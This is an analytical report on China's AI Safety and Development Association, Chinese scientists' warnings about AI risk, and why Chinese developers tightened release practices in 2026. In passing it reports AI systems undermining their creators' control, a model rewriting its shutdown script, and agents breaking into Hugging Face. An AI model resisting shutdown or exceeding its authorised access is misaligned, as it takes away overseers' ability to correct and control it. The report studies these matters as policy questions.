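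CnAISDA's first large event in China was a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on AI safety. Bengio took part, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who has also warned about losing control of AI. CAICT's head gave his warning about AI and weapons there. Chinese companies could have heard foreign concerns at this session, but they did not need CnAISDA to hear Bengio and Hinton, who also spoke at the conference's main forum.

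The plenary's most specific result was the expanded company pledge, which made a vaguer promise on frontier risks. CAICT and the industry alliance, the AIIA, did most of the work behind it. They had drafted the original pledge, which borrowed from the Seoul commitments, two months before CnAISDA existed. The clearest case of a foreign safety idea reaching Chinese companies therefore came before CnAISDA and went through one of its future members.

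Concordia AI counted five new signatories to the expanded version: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecom equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is a main developer of frontier models. Concordia AI describes the five as joining the original 17, so the organisers may have kept DeepSeek on the list even though it was absent from the second round.

Foreign testers have also reached developers directly. Moonshot told the BBC in 2026 that it was talking to Mindgard about the firm's jailbreak findings, and Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Private calls may also have taken place through CnAISDA, but none is publicly known.

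CnAISDA would have trouble getting developers to act on what it told them. After the 2026 World AI Conference, an Asia Society contributor reported that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome. A company with that attitude will respond to the CAC, which can refuse its filing, before it responds to CnAISDA, a network of professors.

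### Developers' practice

CnAISDA has given foreigners some information about Chinese industry. At the Paris launch, CAICT's vice president described the companies' pledge and CAICT's safety benchmark to an audience that included the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by leading US developers. With the expanded pledge, CAICT and the AIIA published summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these fairly generic and of little help in understanding individual companies. The summaries don't show, for example, whether Tencent tests whether its models would help users with pathogens.

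On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door session in Shanghai on evaluating frontier AI and setting standards for it. More than 70 people attended, including company representatives, embassy officials and conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and elsewhere, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The session was a better opportunity to engage developers than a public event, since they may speak more frankly in private.

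The published account names no company, however, and all the named speakers came from Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yao described his team's work on automated evaluation and listed misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a "maturity model" for safety, a type of model that usually grades how systematic an organisation's procedures are. If developers agreed to be graded and CnAISDA published the results, foreigners would learn much more than they did from the 43 practices, but the account mentions no developer that has agreed.

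### Testing

Asia Society notes that CnAISDA leaves testing to its members. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory evaluate models, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. These projects show that China has people who could staff a national testing body, but they don't give CnAISDA results of its own to take to a developer or a foreign government.

The Shanghai laboratory may be the strongest candidate. It trains large models, so its researchers know firsthand how they work, and its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks. But Asia Society's report on the 2026 conference found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory would also be judging its competitors, which gives them a reason to refuse access.

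Open weights solve part of this problem because anyone can test a model once they are released, but by then a bad result can't stop people from downloading it. Asia Society also found that CnAISDA seems to have good relations with Chinese labs but to work with them far less closely than CAISI's testers work with US developers.

### The China–US dialogue

A link to industry would clearly be useful for the government dialogue that Xi and Trump agreed to in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). China could hardly discuss this without considering open-weight models, and its negotiators would need to know what DeepSeek or Moonshot could do to limit the danger.

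CnAISDA has no publicly known official role in the dialogue. China's delegation to the 2024 talks came from ministries, the CAC, the NDRC and a Party commission, and included no CnAISDA members. Sheehan recommends the CAC and its subordinate bodies as the best counterpart for talks on testing and standards, and considers the NDRC a logical leader for the delegation. If the NDRC leads it, CnAISDA's experts might advise from behind the scenes.

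Asia Society argues that any agreement would need advice from CnAISDA, CAISI and the labs. It also sees a practical difficulty, because CAISI is an agency, while CnAISDA is a network in which nobody clearly speaks for all the members. The dialogue might push China to assign testing to a smaller group of members, which would probably help. BAAI would be an awkward choice because it is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organizations.

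People around CnAISDA may already have influenced the diplomacy. In May, Xiao Qian, of a Tsinghua centre that later co-hosted CnAISDA's July session, proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. In September, their governments agreed to set up such a channel. Other experts had made similar proposals, so Xiao's may not have been decisive. Even if it was, scholars influenced diplomats without involving the companies.

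### Policy entrepreneurs and a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, attribute CnAISDA to policy entrepreneurs, people who use their expertise and connections to get an idea adopted. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 gave them and their allies a model to copy.

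In June 2024, Chinese speakers at a BAAI conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. A month later, the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions that seemed intended to take on the national role. A network let the government recognise several of the leading institutions without choosing one.

Singer and colleagues consider the launch a significant victory for the people who had warned about these risks. They also see signs that the group was influencing China's leaders. In April 2025, two months after the launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The session is at best suggestive evidence of the group's influence, because officials had several other sources of advice on AI.

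Others put more weight on China's wish to take part in foreign meetings. In 2024, the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Sheehan writes that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. The network met that November without China as a member. When CnAISDA appeared before the Paris summit, DigiChina read it as a sign that China still wanted to be included in international discussions. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended side events there, described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat, whose main function would probably be to represent China abroad.

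The evidence favours this explanation for the government's support. Singer and colleagues largely agree, writing that official backing probably came mainly from a desire to participate globally. But their account better explains where the idea came from and who pushed it. The experts wanted official standing for their concerns and the government wanted a representative, and CnAISDA could satisfy both without any channel to developers.

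Singer and colleagues also proposed an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China, which was whether the July 2025 conference would produce concrete commitments. The expanded pledge was a modest result by that standard. Three months later, they concluded in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on risks that could affect the whole world.

### Which developers have ties to it

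None of the seven main developers is a founding member of CnAISDA or has a publicly known formal position in it. They are linked to it through its members, especially CAICT.

| Developer | Closest known ties |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | Its co-founder spoke at the Paris launch; signed the 2024 pledge; CAICT has tested its models |
| DeepSeek | Signed the 2024 pledge; CAICT has tested its models |
| Alibaba | Signed the 2024 pledge; CAICT has tested its models; helped with a CAICT report |
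| Tencent | Signed the 2024 pledge; helped with a CAICT report |
| ByteDance | Its cloud arm signed the 2024 pledge |
| MiniMax | Signed the 2024 pledge |
| Moonshot | None known |

Zhipu has the closest personal tie, through Tang Jie, whom Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy identifies as a co-founder of the company. The Paris programme introduced him only as a Tsinghua computer science professor. He talked about stages on the way to artificial general intelligence and called for safety strategies at the level of models, individuals and countries. The published summary doesn't mention Zhipu's own tests or the safety framework the company had promised to publish by the previous day.

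## Whether safety-minded scientists speak for the companies

Like Tang in Paris, most of the Chinese experts whose warnings about AI reach foreigners speak as university professors or heads of state-backed laboratories. Because these scientists are eminent and influential, people are often quick to infer that Chinese AI companies share their fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Several of the Chinese scientists who have warned about AI risks have influence in government, but it would take separate evidence to show that they also speak for Chinese AI companies.

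### The scientists and their warnings

Five names come up most often.

| Scientist | Main post | Public role on AI risk | Closest link to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Heads Tsinghua's College of AI | Convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety | His undergraduate programme supplies AI start-ups with staff |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* | Former president of Baidu |
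| Xue Lan | Heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Chairs CnAISDA | Some of CnAISDA's members test developers' models |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Warned the UN Security Council about extinction | Graded three Chinese developers for the Future of Life Institute |
| Zhou Bowen | Directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chairs TC260's AI safety group | His laboratory trains models and co-wrote a risk framework for developers |

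Yao uses the most alarming language. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues note that Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter, which probably makes it easier for Yao to talk this way. Yao and Xue also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI. In 2023, Zeng signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

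Zhou takes a milder position, arguing that safety should improve in step with capability. According to Concordia AI, he proposed five levels of AI with matching safety standards at the 2025 conference. Systems at the fourth level, which could outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields, would need to be able to reflect on themselves. A developer could accept all of this without slowing down if its safety work kept pace.

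The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, bring together leading computer scientists and policy experts from China and the West. Participants at the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, issued a statement called the Shanghai Consensus. Their earlier statements had treated the worst risks as mostly in the future, but in Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

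The participants wanted developers to provide assurance that their frontier models are safe, and they called for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. These demands on companies would have been less necessary if Chinese developers had already agreed with the scientists and acted accordingly.

Zeng's work for the Future of Life Institute shows the same distance from the companies. He helped grade the three Chinese companies, which received poor average grades in July 2026, though his own marks may have differed from the average.

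### Who signed the statements

One way to check whether companies support the scientists is to see who signed their statements. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, is the only person from a model developer among the Chinese signatories of the Shanghai Consensus that Concordia AI names. StepFun is a start-up outside the seven main companies. Yao, Xue, the former diplomat Fu Ying and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory also signed. Concordia AI names only some of the signatories, so more people from developers may have signed.

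Singer and colleagues write that Chinese academics and "industry leaders" also signed an earlier statement, the 2023 one on extinction, but they don't say which companies the leaders came from. Even a founder's signature is personal unless the company adopts the text. Zhu's signature is good evidence that a senior person at StepFun takes loss of control seriously, but weak evidence that StepFun tests for it.

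Most of the main developers had signed the alliance pledge seven months earlier, but the pledge lacks the red lines the scientists wanted, so signing it doesn't show that the developers agree with the scientists.

A few employees have come closer to the scientists' position, such as those at DeepSeek and Alibaba who co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article on Chinese AI law and those at Zhipu who worked on the guide to open-weight risks. They work on policy or safety, and their employers let them publish, which suggests that the subject isn't taboo inside the companies. But being allowed to publish doesn't show how much their views count when a model is ready for release.

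### What Liang Wenfeng has said

Unlike Yao, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, can speak for a company, but he rarely speaks in public. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, describes two interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024, as the fullest public record of Liang's thinking. In the 2023 interview, Liang said he had bought so many chips mainly out of curiosity. In 2024 he described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as DeepSeek's destination. The company had been open about this goal from the start; 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that it was founded to build "real human-level artificial intelligence".

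A much longer source, a 42-page transcript of a private meeting between Liang and investors, spread online in July 2026. Software had transcribed the recording from 20 May without separating the speakers, and 姚 could not find the original audio. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed that the contents were genuine. DeepSeek did not answer their questions. The transcript is probably reliable on Liang's main arguments, but individual words and figures may be wrong.

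Liang often talked about "restraint" (克制), by which he meant restraint in making money, not caution about dangerous AI. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months, though it could charge more, and it ignores profitable products, such as video generation, that don't lead towards AGI.

He also said that models have learned to reason, are now learning to act as agents, and must next learn continuously, as a new employee does. He said a model that could do this would be able to do almost everything people can, including developing its own successor. He expects robots that do housework and care for the elderly to come after that.

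The scientists have described AI self-improvement as a danger. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told the World AI Conference that July that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Liang treated self-improvement as one stage of a research plan and expected it to make the later stages easier.

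The greatest risk to DeepSeek that Liang named at the investor meeting was that its staff might leave. This doesn't show that he is unconcerned about human extinction, because an investor meeting is an unlikely place to discuss it. But the meeting is the longest record of his views, and it offers little support for the claim that he shares Yao's fear.

Liang also told the investors that he expected to publish even DeepSeek's strongest models, according to the transcript on the business site Huxiu. Under DeepSeek's December policy, such models might have to stay private. The policy is better evidence of the company's position than Liang's talk in May because it sets out what staff must do before a release.

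### What the other companies have said

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has been more openly ambitious than Liang. At the company's cloud conference in September 2025, he called AGI a starting point and said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Yao might agree with Wu about what is possible, but someone can believe AI will become extremely powerful without believing it will be hard to control.

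Zhang Peng's Zhipu, Yang Zhilin's Moonshot and Yan Junjie's MiniMax gave their clearest warnings, which were about hacking and code-breaking, when they released models in 2026.

These statements overlap with the scientists' concern about misuse but barely address their other concern, that AI might escape human control even without misuse. A company can worry about hacking without accepting Yao's larger argument.

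In other settings the companies have talked mainly about their business. MiniMax vice-president Mars Xue (2026) introduced the company at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum with its slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", and its goal of sharing AI with users around the world. Nearly 30 Chinese and foreign entrepreneurs discussed the industry on the opening day of the 2026 World AI Conference. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) lists open source, robots, industrial uses and global governance among the main subjects.

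Xue Lan and Zhou spoke at a safety forum linked to the same conference, where topics included open weights and AI that improves itself, Concordia AI reported. Many of the Chinese companies there seemed more concerned with making AI cheaper to run, according to the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone. The site also quoted Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, as saying he had noticed more discussion of cybersecurity in China.

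Zhipu and MiniMax also had to disclose their risks to investors in prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong, but these documents are a poor guide to what the companies' leaders believe. Lawyers write the risk sections to protect the company if shareholders sue, and they cover threats to the business, such as Zhipu's place on the US Entity List or the copyright suit that Hollywood studios brought against MiniMax. A mention of catastrophic AI risk might therefore reflect only legal caution, and its absence would not prove that the leaders are indifferent.

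### Four kinds of influence

A scientist can matter to a company in several ways, and only one of them amounts to speaking for it:

- Speaking for a company: Liang can promise that DeepSeek will withhold a dangerous model. Yao can't.
- Advising it: a scientist such as Zeng could warn DeepSeek's ethics committee about a model as an invited expert, but the committee would still decide.
- Training its staff: a professor's former students may bring their teacher's concerns to work.
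- Shaping its rules: a scientist can help write a standard that the company later has to meet, or chooses to follow.

Zhang Ya-Qin could speak for Baidu when he was its president, but he advised the *International AI Safety Report* years after leaving. His experience there makes him a better-informed adviser without making his opinions Baidu's.

Tang is the clearest exception because he co-founded Zhipu, but even he seems to have spoken only for himself in Paris.

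### The case for students and rules

The best argument that the scientists matter to companies is based on training and rules. Singer and colleagues describe the Yao Class, Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, as a feeder for some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. The founders of Megvii, which signed the alliance pledge, came from the programme.

DeepSeek depends heavily on young people from Chinese universities. In his 2024 interview, Liang said its researchers were mostly new graduates, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university, and that nobody on the V2 model's team had returned from abroad. Chinese professors were the last people to teach many of these researchers about AI before they began building it.

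Graduates who join DeepSeek also have some freedom to act on what they learned. Liang told investors that assigned projects should take up no more than half of an employee's time, and that staff could choose their own research for the rest. A graduate who has heard Yao's warnings and wants to find out why a model rewrites its shutdown script could start without waiting for management to assign the work.

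Scientists like Yao could plausibly influence companies through their students, but nobody has shown that this changed a model. Yao's students learn mathematics and computer science from him, and they may admire that work while ignoring his politics. They could also spend their free half of the week making models faster. Better evidence would be former students leading safety teams, or a company's researchers crediting a teacher for a test they had introduced.

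The evidence that scientists influence company rules is stronger. DeepSeek's December policy refers to red-line categories from the framework by Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI, ChinaTechNews reported. To explain why it needed a policy, DeepSeek opened the document by pointing to a growing body of research that suggests frontier models may already pose systemic risks, according to the text quoted by 钛媒体. Some of that research probably came from foreign laboratories, and DeepSeek wrote its own tiers instead of adopting the framework's thresholds. Still, Zhou's laboratory influenced DeepSeek's release rules without Zhou having to speak for the company.

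Scientists can also reach companies through the government. Huo Fupeng of the state planning commission praised Zhou's idea that safety should keep pace with capability as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. According to AI Safety in China, Zeng co-led a report for the World Internet Conference that warned of loss of control and threats to human survival. The warnings reached the CAC, which organises the conference and decides whether a chatbot may open to the public. Zheng had the Politburo's attention in April 2025, but he had not yet spoken publicly about loss of control and may not have raised it there.

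This route matters because a company that ignores a professor's speech will still run a test if its filing depends on it.

Scientists' advice can be very slow to become a requirement for companies. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, which Xue chaired, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Five years later, the tests a company must pass to register a chatbot still don't check whether the model resists being shut down.

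## Did official messaging change company practice?

No Chinese rule required the caution that developers began to show in August 2026. The argument that Beijing's safety messages nevertheless caused it has four premises:

1. Developers tightened their practice from August 2026.
2. Officials had stated their concerns before then.
3. A channel carried those concerns to the people who decide on releases.
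4. Other causes explain the change less well.

Good evidence suggests that companies tightened their safety practices, at least on hacking. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax delayed releasing model weights, cut dangerous skills or did both, and DeepSeek wrote a release policy. The other premises behind the claim that official messaging changed company practice are harder to establish.

### The order of events

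| 2026 | State | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 July | Xi calls for open source and for AI under human control | Moonshot launches Kimi K3; Alibaba says Qwen 3.8 will be open |
| 27 July | – | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 14–28 August | – | Zhipu launches GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights for two weeks |
| 14 September | TC260 describes shutdown evasion in Governance Framework 3.0 | – |
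| 16 October | Two ministries propose export controls on AI hacking tools | – |
| Late October | – | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro, trained on less hacking data |
| 3 November | Officials say they are preparing safety standards | – |
| 3 December | – | DeepSeek publishes its policy; MiniMax restricts M4 |

Xi spoke four weeks before Zhipu announced its delay, so his speech could have influenced the company. But the first releases after the speech showed no new restraint. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the speech. The Wire China reported that Xi had also told the same audience to "encourage open-source", so both Moonshot and Alibaba could say they were following him.

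Official statements were also so frequent that almost any company decision would have followed one. The longest gap between state moves in the table is 59 days, so even a release date chosen at random would have fallen within two months of an official message.

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about a week after the ministries proposed their export controls, but it must have decided to filter the model's training data before the proposal came out, because filtering has to happen before training. It might have learned of the ministries' plans privately, or it might have had its own reasons.

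### Nearly three years without visible change

China set out its position on AI safety in October 2023. For the next 33 months, its diplomats repeated that AI must stay under human control, but the companies' public practice barely changed. Zhipu missed its deadline for a safety framework, and a Concordia AI researcher knew of no Chinese developer that had cited safety as a reason to delay an open release. Some of the caution seen since August should have appeared earlier if public messages were enough to produce it.

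Xi mentioned loss of control in a July 2026 speech, which may have strengthened the official message. If the speech had prompted the companies' measures, one would expect them to address loss of control, but Zhipu and Moonshot acted on hacking. DeepSeek's policy does cover loss of control, though it came out four and a half months after the speech.

A better answer starts with Beijing's economic priorities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders promote growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert control when they feel strong. While Chinese companies were far behind, regulators had reason to leave them alone, whatever diplomats said abroad. By July 2026 the companies had nearly caught up in some areas, and K3 took first place on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day. Developers could then reasonably expect stricter treatment. If that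 expectation changed their practices, they were responding to the prospect of regulation rather than to diplomacy.

The early messages may also have had effects that outsiders couldn't see. DeepSeek's unpublished risk evaluation of 2025 is a possible example.

### What each cause would lead one to expect

The possible causes differ in which companies should have acted, which risks they should have addressed and how they should have written about them.

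| Possible cause | Companies that should act | Risks they should address | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official messaging | Those closest to the state | Those officials stress, including loss of control | Chinese, with official phrases |
| More capable models | Those whose models improved most | Whatever the models became better at | Launch documents with test scores |
| EU law | Those with the most European business | All the EU's "systemic" risks | English, with EU terms |
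| US threats | Moonshot, which US officials named | Copying of US models | English, addressed to Washington |
| Customers and investors | Those selling abroad or raising money | Data leaks, hijacked agents, bad publicity | The customers' or investors' own |
| Imitation of US companies | Those that compete with them most directly | The risks in US safety frameworks | US terms and formats |
| Revenue | Those selling access to their models | None in particular | Advertising |

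### A jump in hacking ability

Improvements in model capabilities best explain what the companies did. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all responded to improvements in their models' skills, such as GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits, and described those skills in launch documents.

This cause also explains why practice went unchanged for so long, since earlier open-weight models were much worse at hacking. Kimi K3 fits this explanation less well, because Moonshot published its weights even though the model could sometimes break into a simulated company network. But K3 was clearly weaker than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits.

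News from the United States may also have influenced company practice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) predicted that open-weight models would soon be capable of similar attacks. Developers that read about the break-in had a new reason to worry about their next release.

DeepSeek fits this pattern less well. It wrote the broadest policy of any Chinese developer, even though Concordia AI found its V4-Pro model less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area tested. The company may have been preparing for a stronger model.

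Greater capability could also have influenced the officials. If better hacking tools alarmed both the ministries and the companies, they would act at around the same time even if neither had influenced the other.

### European law

EU law might explain DeepSeek's policy better than official messaging does. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the term DeepSeek uses. A model normally falls into this category if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just above the threshold.

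The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The legal commentator 张 (2026) writes in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* that a free licence removes some paperwork for weaker models but does not exempt those with systemic risk. Developers outside Europe must also comply if they offer AI there, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The duties therefore probably apply to any of the main Chinese developers that offers a model in the EU above the training threshold.

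The EU AI Act's rules for model developers took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also order a developer to withdraw a model. European businesses that build on a model can report its developer to the Commission through a dedicated channel, announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

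The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked extra questions about models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. It isn't publicly known whether any was Chinese. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reported that Brussels did not say whether even OpenAI and Anthropic were on the list. The threat of enforcement is also limited in practice because the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

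The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. In early September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed no Chinese developers among the signatories. It listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. Chinese developers had also stayed out of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations signed. 张 suggests that Chinese developers feel pressure from both Beijing and Europe. Promoting open weights in Europe might lead Beijing to restrict exports, while staying outside the codes invites closer European scrutiny.

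A company can follow a code without signing it, and DeepSeek's policy resembles the EU's Code of Practice in several ways. The code, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), requires signatories to decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable and, where necessary, to publish summaries of their safety frameworks. DeepSeek makes a similar decision before a release, and published its policy as a summary. The code also drops its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, and DeepSeek uses a similar comparison for its lowest tier. The code names four risks that signatories must always examine: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek lists the same risks, except for radiological and nuclear weapons.

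These similarities make some European influence likely, but they don't show that DeepSeek feared a fine. DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which has nearly the same four risks, so the European ideas may have reached the company through Chinese specialists. DeepSeek also treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as synonyms, according to 每日经济新闻. Under the code, companies are expected to decide whether to continue developing a model, while DeepSeek's reported conditions apply only to releases.

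EU law is a poor explanation for the other companies' behaviour. Alibaba has published no safety framework, even though Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software, which should have made Alibaba one of the first to act. Zhipu announced its delay 12 days after enforcement began, but the only danger it cited was hacking.

### American threats

The timing of US threats could explain a change in company practice, but the threats concerned distillation rather than safety. In late July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling US models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Entity List were "on the table".

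Making a model worse at hacking would not answer an accusation of copying. Moonshot also published K3's weights within days of the threats. Zhipu, the first company to delay a release, was already on the Entity List and so had less to lose. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the threats met opposition in the United States, where 76 technology companies published a letter supporting open-weight models.

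The threats may still have had an indirect effect. A Chinese company that expected US hostility had good reason to avoid being the source of a major cyberattack, which would have made a ban much easier to justify.

### Customers and investors

Foreign customers want conflicting things, though some clearly care about safety. In October, EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Later that month, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported that regulators worried about businesses that adopted Chinese AI without understanding the risks.

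But many customers choose these models because they are cheap and can be run on the customers' own computers. 张 reports that the company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95 percent when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek V4. Such customers would welcome better protection against data leaks and hijacked agents, but they can't run the models themselves if developers withhold the weights. Customer pressure is therefore a poor explanation for the measures of August to December.

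Investors could be the reason DeepSeek stayed silent in 2025, since Chinese companies reportedly feared that disclosing risks would hurt market confidence. They could also be the reason it published a policy in December 2026, two weeks after Yicai reported on 31 investors in a large DeepSeek funding round. However, there is no public evidence that any of these investors asked for the policy.

### Imitation and revenue

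Zhipu and MiniMax probably borrowed from US companies, because Zhipu's early access for partners and MiniMax's Cyber edition both resemble Anthropic's earlier limits on Claude Mythos Preview.

Imitation explains the form of Chinese companies' safety measures better than their timing. 刘 placed DeepSeek's policy in the context of OpenAI's account of its safety measures, published on 18 November, and Dario Amodei's call on 30 November for limits on how fast AI can improve itself. DeepSeek could hardly have set up a committee and written a detailed policy in the three days after Amodei's statement, and even the 15 days after OpenAI's account would have been a short time. US safety frameworks had been available to copy for years, but Chinese companies seem to have found these methods useful only once their own models became more dangerous.

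The wish for revenue explains closed models and some delays, but not why Moonshot and MiniMax made their models worse at hacking. It also helps explain why companies can now be cautious. In November 2025, Zhipu's product director, Zixuan Li, told ChinaTalk that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". A company that opens its models to become known abroad has less need to open them once it is known there.

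### The companies' stated reasons

None of the four companies publicly cited an official speech as its reason. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax cited what their models could do. At the start of its policy, DeepSeek cited a large rise in models' capabilities and a growing body of research.

This silence is only weak evidence against state influence, because a company can respond to the state and give a different reason. When DeepSeek explained earlier how it filtered training data, it said it wanted to help people use its models. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* reports that Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry at the time. DeepSeek's transparency page on the same subject also closely matches what the filing standard requires.

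The December policy probably has a different origin, because no binding Chinese rule asks for capability tiers or tests for loss of control.

### Private talks and the fear of regulation

The commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu are the most plausible channel for official influence on the companies. They began in June, two months before Zhipu's delay. In July, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China guessed on the firm's podcast that Beijing would create a gap between hosted access to a model and the release of its weights, during which the model would undergo a strict security assessment. Zhipu's delay in August was very similar to what she described.

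Schaefer based her guess on regulators' efforts to balance competitive models, cybersecurity and control over Chinese technology. She thought they would fear attacks on China's own infrastructure, and blame if criminals used a Chinese model abroad. Uren likewise expected the Party to restrict releases because hacking with Chinese models would embarrass it. These motives would explain why companies that wanted to please officials addressed hacking risks first, even though Xi had spoken about loss of control over AI.

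Zhipu may therefore have acted early to avoid a stricter rule. But that would be a response to private pressure from a ministry that could block exports, and it wouldn't show that summit speeches had any effect. The October proposal also gave open-source releases an automatic licence, which should have reduced the companies' fear. DeepSeek and MiniMax still announced stricter measures in December, but by then officials had promised new safety standards.

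Public messages could still have helped people inside the companies who already wanted more caution. After July, for example, a safety manager at Zhipu who asked for two more weeks of testing could remind impatient colleagues that Xi had called for early warning and human control.
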